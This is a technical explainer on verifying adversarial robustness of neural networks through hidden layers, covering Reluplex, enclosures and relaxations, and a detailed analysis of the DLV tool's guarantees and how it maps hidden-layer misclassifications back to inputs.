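# Verifying adversarial robustness in hidden layers and checking candidate perturbations back at the input

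## Hidden layers, candidates and the three ways a check can end

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. The property researchers study most is adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. Trained networks often lack it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes modifications, some too small for people to notice, that cause a network to misclassify an input. Testing can find such failures but cannot show that none remain, whereas a verifier's answer must come with a guarantee.

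Many verifiers do part of their work by searching the values that neurons in the hidden layers might take, or by searching a simplified copy of the network. They report any values that would make the output wrong, but perhaps no permitted input produces them. The values are only possible evidence that the network isn't robust until someone traces them back to a permitted input or shows that no such input exists.

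### The network and the question

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list that becomes the next layer's input. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), define a layer as a weight matrix A, a list of biases b and an activation function f, which together turn the list x into f(Ax + b). The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Each entry in a layer's list is the value of one neuron.

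Most of the verification literature concentrates on one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its incoming value z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Bollig's first example has three hidden neurons whose values are ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives the larger of x1 and x2. For the input (3, 2), the hidden values are (1, 2, 0) and the output is 3.

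That list (1, 2, 0) is an activation, meaning the values that the neurons of one layer take for a given input. An activation function is the rule a single neuron applies. Cutting the network at a hidden layer splits it into a front part F, which turns inputs into activations, and a back part B, which turns activations into outputs. The whole network computes B(F(x)), and each part is itself a network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) write the back part as a separate network in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, with the old hidden layer as its input layer and the same weights.

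*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. These inputs form a box around x called the perturbation region. The definition has changed little since. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) allows other measures of distance and states the condition in terms of a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust at x exactly when the margin is positive throughout the region.

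If the network gives a wrong output for an input in the region, that input is a counterexample. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample directly, so the query describes the bad outcome. The answers can therefore seem reversed, because "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

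### Why an exact answer is expensive

Verification is hard only because of the ReLUs. If every neuron passed on its weighted sum unchanged, the network would be a single linear formula, and verification would be a linear program (a search for a point satisfying a list of linear inequalities), which computers can solve in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concludes that the activation function determines how hard such questions about inputs are.

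With ReLUs the formula is still linear once the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed. A verifier could try every pattern and solve one linear program for each, which means up to 2^n programs for n neurons. Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that this exponential growth occurred in practice as well as in theory. They tested 45 networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so about 10^90 conceivable patterns.

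The Reluplex algorithm fixes a neuron as active or inactive only after repairs that take less computation have failed. It settled most of the properties it was tested on, but it was still slow. At one of the five inputs tested for robustness, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that a fast way to find solutions would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No such method is known. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. If q1, q2 and q3 represent a clause's three conditions,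 with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. A verification query can then check whether these values can add up to the number of clauses, which solves the puzzle.

The result is right, but the 2017 proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra piece that forces each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that every value from 0 to 1 passed the original piece. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, is zero only at 0 and 1.

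The other gap was in the argument that a solution can be checked quickly. This requires the solution to be short, and Katz and colleagues had given no bound on the length of the numbers involved. Sälzer and Lange guess which neurons are on or off, rather than the input, and solve the rest with a linear program. Their approach also shows that the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit, but otherwise it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output.

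Having few inputs does not make verification easy in general either. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification remains NP-hard for networks with one input and one output.

These statements describe the worst case, and verifiers have improved greatly in practice since 2017. Current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, according to Troxell and colleagues. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) names α,β-CROWN, which propagates guaranteed bounds on the value of every neuron, as the state of the art. Much of the gain comes from approximating some steps. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), ReLU networks can be solved exactly, but verifiers often relax the problem for efficiency and enclose the output within bounds.

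### Starting from a hidden layer

Cutting the network also makes the problem smaller, because the back part contains fewer ReLUs than the whole, and almost nothing is left to search if the cut is just before the last layer. Worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so removing the front part can make an otherwise infeasible query routine.

A second reason to use hidden layers is that they may describe the input in more useful terms than pixels do. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) repeats the common observation that representations in image networks become more abstract with depth. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) focuses on neurons in the penultimate layer because earlier studies found that people can interpret what they encode. If a neuron responds to the curvature of a road, for example, then a condition on that neuron is a condition on road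 curvature, which nobody knows how to write in terms of pixels. This reason is weaker than the first because a neuron that people can interpret may still be unreliable.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the query format that many verifiers use in their annual competition, let users constrain only the network's input and output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds declarations for hidden layers. A hidden value in such a query is still the value that the network computes from its input, so the query does not by itself split the network at that layer.

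At the input, the permitted set is a box that takes one line to write down, but cutting the network at a hidden layer loses this simple description. The layers before the cut transform the box into the reachable set, which is the set of activations that inputs in the perturbation region actually produce. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) points out that the corresponding set at the output of a multi-layer network is hard to optimise over because it is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The same problem arises at hidden layers fed by earlier ReLUs. Describing the reachable set exactly would bring back much of the work that the cut was meant to save.

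So a method that starts from a hidden layer generally searches a larger and simpler set of activations, and some of what it finds will be artefacts. A candidate is an activation that gives a wrong output and that nobody has yet checked at the input. A solution of a simplified network is also called a candidate if it gives a wrong output in that network.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The smallest useful example has one number x as its input and two hidden neurons:

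h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), output = h1 + h2.

Suppose any output above 0.8 is wrong. The front part turns x into the pair (h1, h2), and the back part adds h1 and h2. The two neurons are never active together, because h2 is zero when x is positive and h1 is zero when x is negative. The output is therefore the distance of x from zero.

A search that looks only at the back part cannot use this fact. It accepts any pair of non-negative numbers whose sum, which is the output, exceeds 0.8. Two such pairs are (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with outputs 0.9 and 1.0. Checking a candidate means finding its preimage, the set of all inputs that produce it, and determining whether any of those inputs lies in the perturbation region.

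| Perturbation region | Candidate | Preimage | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | (0.9, 0) | x = 0.9 | Realisable: x = 0.9 is a counterexample |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | (0.9, 0) | x = 0.9 | Spurious: the only input lies outside the region |
| Either | (0.5, 0.5) | empty | Spurious: no input produces it |

Neither kind of spurious candidate shows that the network fails on the region being checked. The pair (0.9, 0) does, however, correspond to a real wrong output just outside the narrow region, and a check would include it if the region were widened to 0.9. The pair (0.5, 0.5) will never become a real counterexample, however wide the region becomes.

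In two dimensions, you can see at a glance which case applies. In a real network, an activation may come from many inputs or from none. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that even deciding whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different activations is coNP-complete. Practical methods therefore often search for a suitable input and stop after a while. If the search finds none, it has not established any of the three results in the table, because it may have missed an input that exists.

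Katz and colleagues work through the equations for this same small network, showing how a candidate becomes an input. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, raises the output to 0.5, then raises h1 to 0.5 to match. But x is still 0, which would make h1 zero, so the values contradict one another. The algorithm next raises the value entering the first neuron to 0.5, then x itself, and finally sets the value entering the second neuron to −0.5, which leaves h2 at zero. All the values are now consistent, and x = 0.5 answers the query. Reluplex keeps the input in the same system of equations throughout, so its check is part of its search, whereas a method that has discarded the front part of the network needs a separate check.

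### Enclosures and relaxations

When the perturbation region is known, the search doesn't need to cover all non-negative pairs. If the region is −0.5 to 0.5, for example, the reachable set consists of two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5). The largest output on this set is 0.5, which is below 0.8, so the network is safe.

An enclosure is a simple shape guaranteed to contain the whole reachable set. The simplest is a box, which records the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. Here both neurons range from 0 to 0.5, so the smallest box is the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). This box excludes the candidate (0.9, 0), because 0.9 is out of range. But it contains (0.5, 0.5), whose output is 1.0, so the verifier cannot finish the proof. No enclosing box can exclude this point, because a box treats the neurons as independent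 and so allows both to take their highest value at once.

A relaxation can keep part of the connection. It replaces each neuron's exact function with inequalities that every true value satisfies. Wong and Kolter use the following ones for a ReLU whose incoming value z lies between a negative lower bound ℓ and a positive upper bound u:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The last inequality describes the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example z is x for the first neuron and −x for the second, and both range from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper lines are

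h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.25 and h2 ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

Adding them cancels x and leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5. This bound proves the network safe and equals the true maximum. The inequalities confine the activations to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Most of that triangle is also unreachable, including (0.25, 0.25), but no point in it has an output above 0.5. An enclosure can therefore include many unreachable activations and still be tight enough to prove the property being checked.

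Relaxations do not always work so well. One family of test networks in Troxell and colleagues computes ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where both neurons receive the same number s and b is larger than c. The difference can never be negative. Suppose s ranges from −1 to 1, with b = 0.5 and c = 0. At s = −0.5 the relaxation allows the first neuron to be 0 and the second to be 0.25, which gives a difference of −0.25. If negative values count as wrong, this is a candidate. Unlike the earlier candidates, it comes with a value of s, so a first check takes one forward pass, an ordinary run of the network. At s = −0.5 both neurons give 0, so the candidate is spurious. That run rules out a negative difference only at s = −0.5. Ruling it out at every other value requires a separate argument, that raising the bias can never lower a ReLU's output.

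This problem does affect verifiers in current use. Troxell and colleagues built another family of networks from pairs of neurons that receive w·x plus one bias and −w·x plus another, much like h1 and h2 above. They chose the biases so that at least one neuron in each pair is always active, which is enough to make the correct class win. Bounds that treat the neurons separately don't capture this, since they allow both neurons in a pair to be inactive together. All 14 instances are robust by construction, and each verifier had ten minutes per instance. PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. A fifth verifier, nnenum, did not support the networks' structure. Most verifiers based on relaxation begin with independent bounds and tighten them later with more computation, so their results presumably depend largely on how well they recover the connection between paired neurons.

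### What a proof settles and a candidate does not

The square and the triangle illustrate an asymmetry that every method of this kind relies on. Suppose the back part of the network gives a correct output for every activation in an enclosure. Any input in the perturbation region produces an activation in the reachable set, which lies inside the enclosure, so the network's output for that input is correct. The argument requires no preimages or search at the input, and it holds however much of the enclosure is unreachable.

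However, a wrong output in the enclosure is inconclusive, because the enclosure alone doesn't show whether that output belongs to the reachable set or to the surplus. Wong and Kolter state that their method flags every adversarial example within the permitted distance but may also flag some harmless inputs. They explain that overly loose bounds on individual neurons make this problem worse, because an imagined adversary can then choose later activations that correspond to no actual input.

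A candidate can fail the check even when the network is unsafe. If the threshold in the small example is lowered so that outputs above 0.4 are wrong, and the region is still −0.5 to 0.5, the triangle contains the candidate (0.25, 0.25), which has an output of 0.5. No input produces this candidate, so it is spurious. But the input x = 0.5 is in the region and also gives an output of 0.5, so the network is not safe. Because ruling out one candidate does not settle whether the network is safe, many verifiers respond to a spurious candidate with refinement, which means making the enclosure or the simplified network more exact and searching again.

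## The DLV tool: searching for misclassifications layer by layer

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) is an early tool that searches hidden layers for misclassifications. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues designed it for image classifiers and described it in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). One of their networks, which classifies handwritten digits, has 630,016 ReLUs, compared with 300 in the networks that Reluplex handled. They doubted that a method that encodes a whole network as one set of constraints could scale to that size. DLV instead works on one layer at a time and tests a finite number of activations near the one the original input produces.

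The paper's theorems guarantee that, for a given region and family of changes, the search finds a misclassification if one exists. However, DLV, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, does not meet all of the theorems' premises.

### Regions, manipulations and ladders

Huang and colleagues define safety at layer k using a region η_k around the activation that an input x produces there. Layer 0 is the input itself, and η_0 is the perturbation region, which the user chooses. The network is safe for x and η_k if every activation in η_k leads to the same class as x. The definition allows η_k to include activations that no input can produce.

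A region contains infinitely many activations, so DLV searches it in steps. A *manipulation* changes the values of some neurons by fixed amounts. In the tool, each neuron chosen for the search can increase by a set step, decrease by the same step or stay the same, and at least one must change. Two chosen neurons therefore allow 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations. Each manipulation defines a box with the old activation at one corner and the new one at the opposite corner. A set of manipulations is *valid* if its boxes surround the old activation on all sides.

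A *ladder* is a chain of activations that starts at the activation of x. Each manipulation leads to the next activation, and the chain stops when another step would leave the region. Since several manipulations are available at every point, the ladders form a tree. The tree must be complete, meaning it includes every valid manipulation from every activation it reaches. It must also be covering, meaning its boxes together fill the region. DLV then checks whether any two neighbouring activations on a ladder have different classes. If none do, the network is *safe with respect to the manipulations*.

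This property is weaker than safety, because a wrong class can appear inside a box whose corners are classified correctly. Suppose the search varies a single neuron, which starts at 0 and moves in steps of 1, and the output is wrong only when the neuron is between 0.4 and 0.6. The activations 0 and 1 have the same class, so the ladder misses the error. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation *minimal* if every activation between its two ends has the same class as at least one of them. The step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because the class at 0.5 matches neither end. A step from 0 to 0.5 is minimal, because every activation along it has either the correct class found at 0 or the wrong class found at 0.5.

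### Linking neighbouring layers

The search can run at any layer, so the results at different layers have to fit together. Write φ_k for the function that turns activations of layer k−1 into activations of layer k, and ψ_k for a mapping in the opposite direction. Definition 6 of the paper has three conditions. Each region lies in the space of its own layer, each contains the activation of x, and

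η_{k−1} ⊆ ψ_k(η_k).

If ψ_k is the exact inverse, ψ_k(η_k) contains every activation of layer k−1 that φ_k maps into η_k. The third condition then means that φ_k maps everything in η_{k−1} into η_k. If this holds at every layer from the input onwards, η_k encloses the reachable set at layer k.

Definition 7 similarly links manipulations in adjacent layers. A manipulation at layer k−1 leads from one activation to another, and φ_k maps both to layer k. The manipulation is *refinable* if a sequence of valid manipulations at layer k leads exactly from the first mapped activation to the second. If every valid manipulation in η_{k−1} is refinable, the manipulations at layer k are a *refinement by layer* of those at layer k−1.

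The table below lists four implications. "Fully safe" means that every activation in the region has the same class as x, and "safe on its ladders" means that the class does not change along a complete and covering set of ladders.

| Result | What the search or proof has established | Extra premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Layer k is fully safe | None | Layer k is safe on its ladders |
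| Theorem 2 | Layer k is safe on its ladders | The manipulations at layer k are minimal | Layer k is fully safe |
| Theorem 3 | Layer k is safe on its ladders | Refinement by layer (Definition 7) | Layer k−1 is safe on its ladders |
| Consequence of Definition 6 | Layer k is fully safe | ψ_k is the exact inverse of φ_k | Layer k−1 is fully safe |

Theorem 1 holds because the ladders consist of activations in the region. For Theorem 2, suppose that every activation on the ladders had the class of x but some other activation in the region did not. That activation would lie in one of the boxes, because the ladders cover the region. Its class would differ from the classes at both ends of the manipulation that defines the box, so the manipulation would not be minimal.

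The argument for Theorem 3 starts from a ladder at layer k−1 that changes class in one step. The two ends of that step have different classes, and so do the corresponding activations at layer k. By Definition 7, a path of manipulations connects the layer-k activations, so the class must change somewhere along it. Moving to a deeper layer therefore preserves every change of class that the shallower ladders show, and it may reveal new ones because one step at the shallower layer can become several at the deeper layer.

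The last implication is the enclosure argument from the previous section. Repeating it layer by layer extends safety back to the input, so minimality has to hold at only one layer. If DLV finds no change of class at that layer, Theorem 2 implies that the layer is fully safe, and Definition 6 extends the result to all the shallower layers.

A misclassification found at a hidden layer may not correspond to any input in η_0. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the square enclosing the reachable set is a valid η_1 under Definition 6, but it contains the spurious candidate (0.5, 0.5). For each misclassification at a hidden layer, Huang and colleagues therefore require checking whether some input in η_0 produces it. DLV uses a constraint solver to look for such an input.

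The procedure can start at any layer. DLV chooses a region and a set of manipulations that are meant to satisfy the two definitions, then tests the ladders. If the class changes, it stops and reports a misclassification. Otherwise it reports the layer as safe and moves one layer deeper, until it reaches the output. DLV relies on Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether logical formulas about, for example, real numbers have a solution.

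### Nine points that miss a change of class

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy exceeds 99%. The input is x = (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends by 1.0 in each direction:

η_0 = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11].

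The step is also 1.0, so each ladder reaches the edge of the region in one move. DLV tests nine points, combining 2.59, 3.59 or 4.59 as the first coordinate with 0.11, 1.11 or 2.11 as the second. All nine have the same class, although the class changes elsewhere in the region. The input layer is therefore safe on its ladders but not fully safe, which by Theorem 2 means the steps cannot have been minimal.

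DLV then moves to the first hidden layer. It picks two of the 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19, and lets them vary by 3.6 and 3.52 on either side of their values for x. According to Huang and colleagues, the new region satisfies Definition 6 and the new steps are a refinement by layer. When they map the resulting activations back to the plane, one corresponds to a point in the other class that checking the nine input points had missed.

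A hidden layer can therefore supply better test points than a coarse grid at the input, but it is less clear that the hidden layer was needed. A grid with steps of 0.1 would have put 441 points in the same square, and a network this small could classify them almost instantly. The theory also did not ensure that steps on neurons 17 and 19 would succeed, because nobody had shown that those steps were minimal either.

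### Where the tool departs from the theorems

Manipulations of digital images can be made minimal. A pixel's brightness takes one of 256 values, so a change of one grey level skips no possible value. But an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and letting each one stay the same, rise or fall by one grey level gives 3^784 images, or about 10^374. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is impractical and that establishing minimality is generally intractable for a deep network. They rely on refinement to make the steps finer from layer to layer, but finer steps need not be minimal. Hidden neurons also have no equivalent of a grey level, so the argument from discrete pixels does not justify any particular step size for them.

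Exact refinement also tended to produce very small steps, which made the ladders too long to test. Huang and colleagues therefore adopted a weaker version, Definition 9, with a precision ε. It lets a shallower step end anywhere in the box between two neighbouring activations on the deeper path, rather than exactly on the path, provided those activations are at most ε apart. They set ε to 0.1 for the two-dimensional network and to 1.0 for the image networks, where the step was also 1.0.

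This change appears to break Theorem 3. In the earlier one-neuron example, the output was wrong only between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a step at the shallower layer leads to 0.5, while the deeper path goes from 0 to 1. The weaker definition accepts this with ε = 1.0, but the deeper path shows no change of class and the shallower one does. This is an inference from the definitions, and Huang and colleagues do not report such a case.

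DLV needs another shortcut because there are too many combinations to search. With 150 chosen neurons, each of which can go up, go down or stay put, there are 3^150 combinations, or about 4 × 10^71. DLV divides the neurons into small groups called features and assumes that these are independent. In the image experiments, a feature has five neurons and therefore 3^5 = 243 combinations, so searching 30 features separately requires only 7,290. DLV also takes one activation from each feature and works through these in sequence. It can follow one fixed order or explore many orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples branches at random and returns more often to the promising ones. Even so, Huang and colleagues describe the computation needed for verification as exponential in the number of features and prohibitive for larger images.

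If the features are not independent, the search can miss misclassifications. Suppose the later layers of a network add two neurons from different features and misclassify the input whenever the sum is above 0.8. If both neurons start at zero, moving either one to 0.5 leaves the classification correct, but moving both to 0.5 makes it wrong. A search over many orders may find that combination, but the tree search is guaranteed to converge only with unlimited sampling.

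DLV also varies only a small fraction of the neurons. At the starting layer it picks those whose values are furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing neurons by their derivatives, which worked less well. For each neuron picked, DLV then picks one in the next layer that receives its value, again preferring neurons with extreme values. Searching so few neurons is a sensible way to look for misclassifications, but it cannot rule them out. On MNIST the search varied at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer, or 0.7%. On the largest network it varied at most 20,000 of the 3,211,264 neurons in the second layer.

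In a fully connected layer, a small change to one input usually changes most of the active neurons. If η_k fixes the unchosen neurons at their values for x, it excludes the activations of nearly all nearby inputs, and Definition 6 fails. If η_k leaves them free, Definition 6 can hold, but ladders that never change those neurons do not cover the region. In either case, a search that finds no misclassification does not establish safety at the input.

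The image experiments are also harder to interpret because they start at the first or second hidden layer. The settings Huang and colleagues list fix how far each chosen neuron's activation may change, but define no perturbation region at the input. A "safe" verdict therefore applies to a set of activations, and it is unclear which images the verdict covers.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues objected more generally that a "safe" verdict from DLV depends on assuming that a finite set of points correctly represents an infinite region, whereas Reluplex can rule out irregularities between the points. Huang and colleagues replied that the benefit of handling continuous spaces directly was not yet clear. They cited an earlier argument that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. That may help explain why a search in fixed steps often succeeds, but it does little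 to show what a failed search proves. Huang and colleagues' own two-dimensional example contains the kind of irregularity that Katz and colleagues had in mind.

If DLV traces a misclassification to an input in the perturbation region, and a forward pass confirms the wrong class, the counterexample is real regardless of the shortcuts used to find it. A report that a layer is safe means only that DLV found no change of class among the activations it tested. Any stronger conclusion needs a separate proof that the premises of the theorems hold in that case.

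### Disagreement over "sound" and "complete"

Later surveys describe this guarantee in conflicting ways, partly because "sound" and "complete" mean different things in different papers. Huang and colleagues call their method sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal, where "complete" means that the search finds every misclassification. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use "sound" in the more usual sense given in the previous section, so missing a misclassification is a failure of soundness. They class the original DLV as complete, but sound only when its search tree is minimal.

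Liu and colleagues place DLV among the methods that combine search with an analysis of reachable sets, and they knew of no other method that searched the hidden layers. They also wrote a simplified version, which computes a box around the reachable set at each layer and samples each neuron separately, moving up and down from its value for the original input. If a sampled activation gives a wrong output, the program tries to find an input that produces that activation. It reports that the property holds only if the box at the output layer lies entirely within the permitted outputs. The simplified version is therefore sound but not complete, and its sampling serves only to find counterexamples.

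Other surveys credit DLV with stronger guarantees. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls it sound and complete, and concludes that if the search finds no misclassification, none exists for the region and manipulations considered. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also classes it as sound and complete, but notes that it reduces an infinite neighbourhood to a finite set of points. Both descriptions fit the theory when the manipulations are minimal, but the classification by Liu and colleagues is more accurate for the tool as built.

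Huang, first author of the DLV paper, also led the 2018 survey of safety and trustworthiness. In it, Huang and colleagues repeat that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. They add that later work showed how to guarantee minimality with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

### A return to the input

That later work, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), searches pixels instead of hidden layers. It treats the search as a game in which one player selects a feature of the image and the other changes pixels within it. The features are visible parts of the image, found with a standard image-processing method, so the search does not need access to the network's weights. Wicker and colleagues also proved that checking a grid of images suffices if the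 grid is fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, extended this into a tool called DeepGame. Let d be the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell, so that every input in the region lies within d/2 of a grid point. Let g be the margin at that grid point, and let L_a and L_b be the Lipschitz constants for the winning class and a rival. Between the grid point and the input, the winner's score can fall by at most L_a·d/2 and the rival's can rise by at most L_b·d/2. The rival therefore cannot overtake the winner if

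d ≤ 2g / (L_a + L_b).

If this holds at every grid point and for every rival class, there are no misclassified points between correctly classified grid points. The distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid then differs from the true minimum by at most d/2. DLV has no comparable rule for choosing its steps. The same reasoning could in principle apply to the layers after a cut in the network, but the search would have to vary every neuron at the cut rather than a selected few.

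The required grid can be very fine. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and both constants are 10, which gives d ≤ 0.05. For Euclidean distance on 784 pixels, d is 28 times the step in each pixel, so the step can be at most about 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than half a grey level. For one MNIST image, Wu and colleagues report that no adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.012, while the nearest one they had found was at 2.84. More computation narrows the gap between these bounds, but each improvement to the lower bound can take hours once the search tree is large.

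DeepGame also found misclassifications faster than DLV and changed fewer pixels. Wu and colleagues ran both tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with a limit of ten minutes. On MNIST, DeepGame changed an average of 6.1 pixels and took 4.1 seconds, compared with 13.0 pixels and 181 seconds for DLV. On CIFAR10, DeepGame averaged 2.9 pixels and 5.1 seconds, compared with 3.5 pixels and 158 seconds for DLV.

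## The DLV tool: turning a hidden-layer misclassification back into an image

A change of class on one of DLV's ladders concerns only the layers after the one being searched. To show that the whole network misclassifies something, DLV has to find an input that produces the activation. Huang and colleagues define the check as follows. Let a be the misclassified activation, Pre_0(a) its preimage at the input and η_0 the perturbation region. The candidate is realisable if

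Pre_0(a) ∩ η_0 ≠ ∅,

and spurious if the intersection is empty.

Huang and colleagues also give a weaker check for searches that start at a hidden layer without a perturbation region. It requires only that some input produces the activation a and gets a different class from the original. This check applies to DLV's image experiments because their settings fix no region at the input. An image that passes may differ from the original by any amount, so someone still has to measure the difference before calling it a counterexample for a particular region.

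### What the mapping adds

DLV also uses the mapping to classify activations. For each activation, DLV looks for one input that produces it and runs the whole network on that input. Huang and colleagues note that any such input will do, because all inputs in the preimage have the same class. If the network is split into a front part F and a back part B, and inputs x and y both produce the activation a, then B(F(x)) and B(F(y)) both equal B(a).

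But the same fact means that DLV doesn't need an input to find the class of a. It could run the back part of the network directly on a, which takes less work than a full forward pass and far less than solving a constraint problem. The mapping is useful because it can show that some input produces a, which the back part cannot.

Whether an activation has a corresponding image matters mainly when the back part misclassifies that activation. A faster procedure would classify every activation on the ladders with the back part and map only the misclassified ones back to images. DLV's MNIST search has up to 7,290 combinations to test, so this could avoid thousands of solver calls per image. DLV's order has the advantage that every error it reports comes from a full run on an actual image, but the faster procedure could keep that advantage by ending with the same run.

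### Inverting one layer

DLV inverts different types of layer in different ways. For piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, it passes the layer's equations to the SMT solver Z3. How hard these equations are to solve depends on how many layers they cover, and those for a single ReLU layer are easy.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, study the same problem for networks that generate images from a short list of numbers. They want to recover the list from the image. For one layer h = ReLU(Wx + b), where w_i is row i of W, they look for an x that satisfies

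w_i·x + b_i = h_i for every neuron with h_i > 0,

w_i·x + b_i ≤ 0 for every neuron with h_i = 0.

The values in h already show which neurons are active, so a linear program is enough, without guessing an activation pattern. If the perturbation region is a box, it adds two linear inequalities per input, so the full check is still a linear program.

Bollig's notes use a three-neuron layer with values ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). For the activation (1, 2, 0), the conditions are x1 − x2 = 1, x2 = 2 and −x2 ≤ 0, and the only solution is (3, 2). For (0, 2, 0), the first condition becomes x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so x2 is 2 and x1 can be any number up to 2. For (1, 2, 0.5), x2 would have to be both 2 and −0.5, so no input produces this activation, and the solver's failure to find one proves that the candidate is spurious.

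For sigmoid layers, DLV applies the inverse function directly. The sigmoid turns z into h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1, and its inverse is z = ln(h/(1 − h)). For example, a neuron with value 0.8 must have received about 1.39. If a manipulation has pushed the neuron's value to 1.2, the inverse is undefined, because no sigmoid produces that value. Once z is known, the layer's input x must satisfy the linear equations Wx + b = z, which may have one solution, many or none.

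Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small block of neurons. If a block of four has a maximum of 0.7, at least one of the four neurons is 0.7 and the others can be anything up to 0.7. Inverting the layer therefore means choosing values for the block, and a poor choice can make the earlier layers impossible to invert. DLV inverts a pooling layer together with a neighbouring layer, so it doesn't have to fix the activation between the two in advance.

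### Inverting layers one after another

Starting from an activation at a deeper layer k, DLV computes one at layer k−1, then one at layer k−2, and so on down to the input. Huang and colleagues do not discuss whether to solve for all of these at once, but their description fits a sequence of separate problems, because DLV computes each activation from the one at the next layer and they describe the solver as failing at a particular layer. Their special treatment of pooling also suggests separate problems, since a joint system for all the layers up to k would not need it.

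Solving in sequence can reach a dead end even when a matching input exists. In the small network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), suppose the next layer computes z = h1 + h2 and the candidate is z = 1. The first step back is to find two non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and (0.5, 0.5) is a valid answer. The second step is to find an x that produces (0.5, 0.5), but there is none. Other answers to the first step would have worked, since x = 1 produces (1, 0) and x = −1 produces (0, 1), both of which give z = 1.

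The first step has infinitely many answers, and only these two correspond to an input. A solver that tends to return corner points might find one of them, but nothing in the first problem favours them. A joint problem would include x from the start, so (0.5, 0.5) would not be a solution.

When the solver finds no point at some layer, Huang and colleagues conclude that the candidate has no corresponding input, and DLV discards it. That conclusion is too strong for a sequential method. How much a failure proves depends on where it happens:

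| Where the solver fails | What this proves |
|---|---|
| Candidate at layer 1, and the solver proves that no input fits | No input produces the candidate |
| Candidate at a deeper layer k, and the solver proves that no activation of layer k−1 fits | No input produces the candidate |
| A later step on the way back | No input produces the intermediate activation that the solver chose |
| The solver runs out of time | Nothing |

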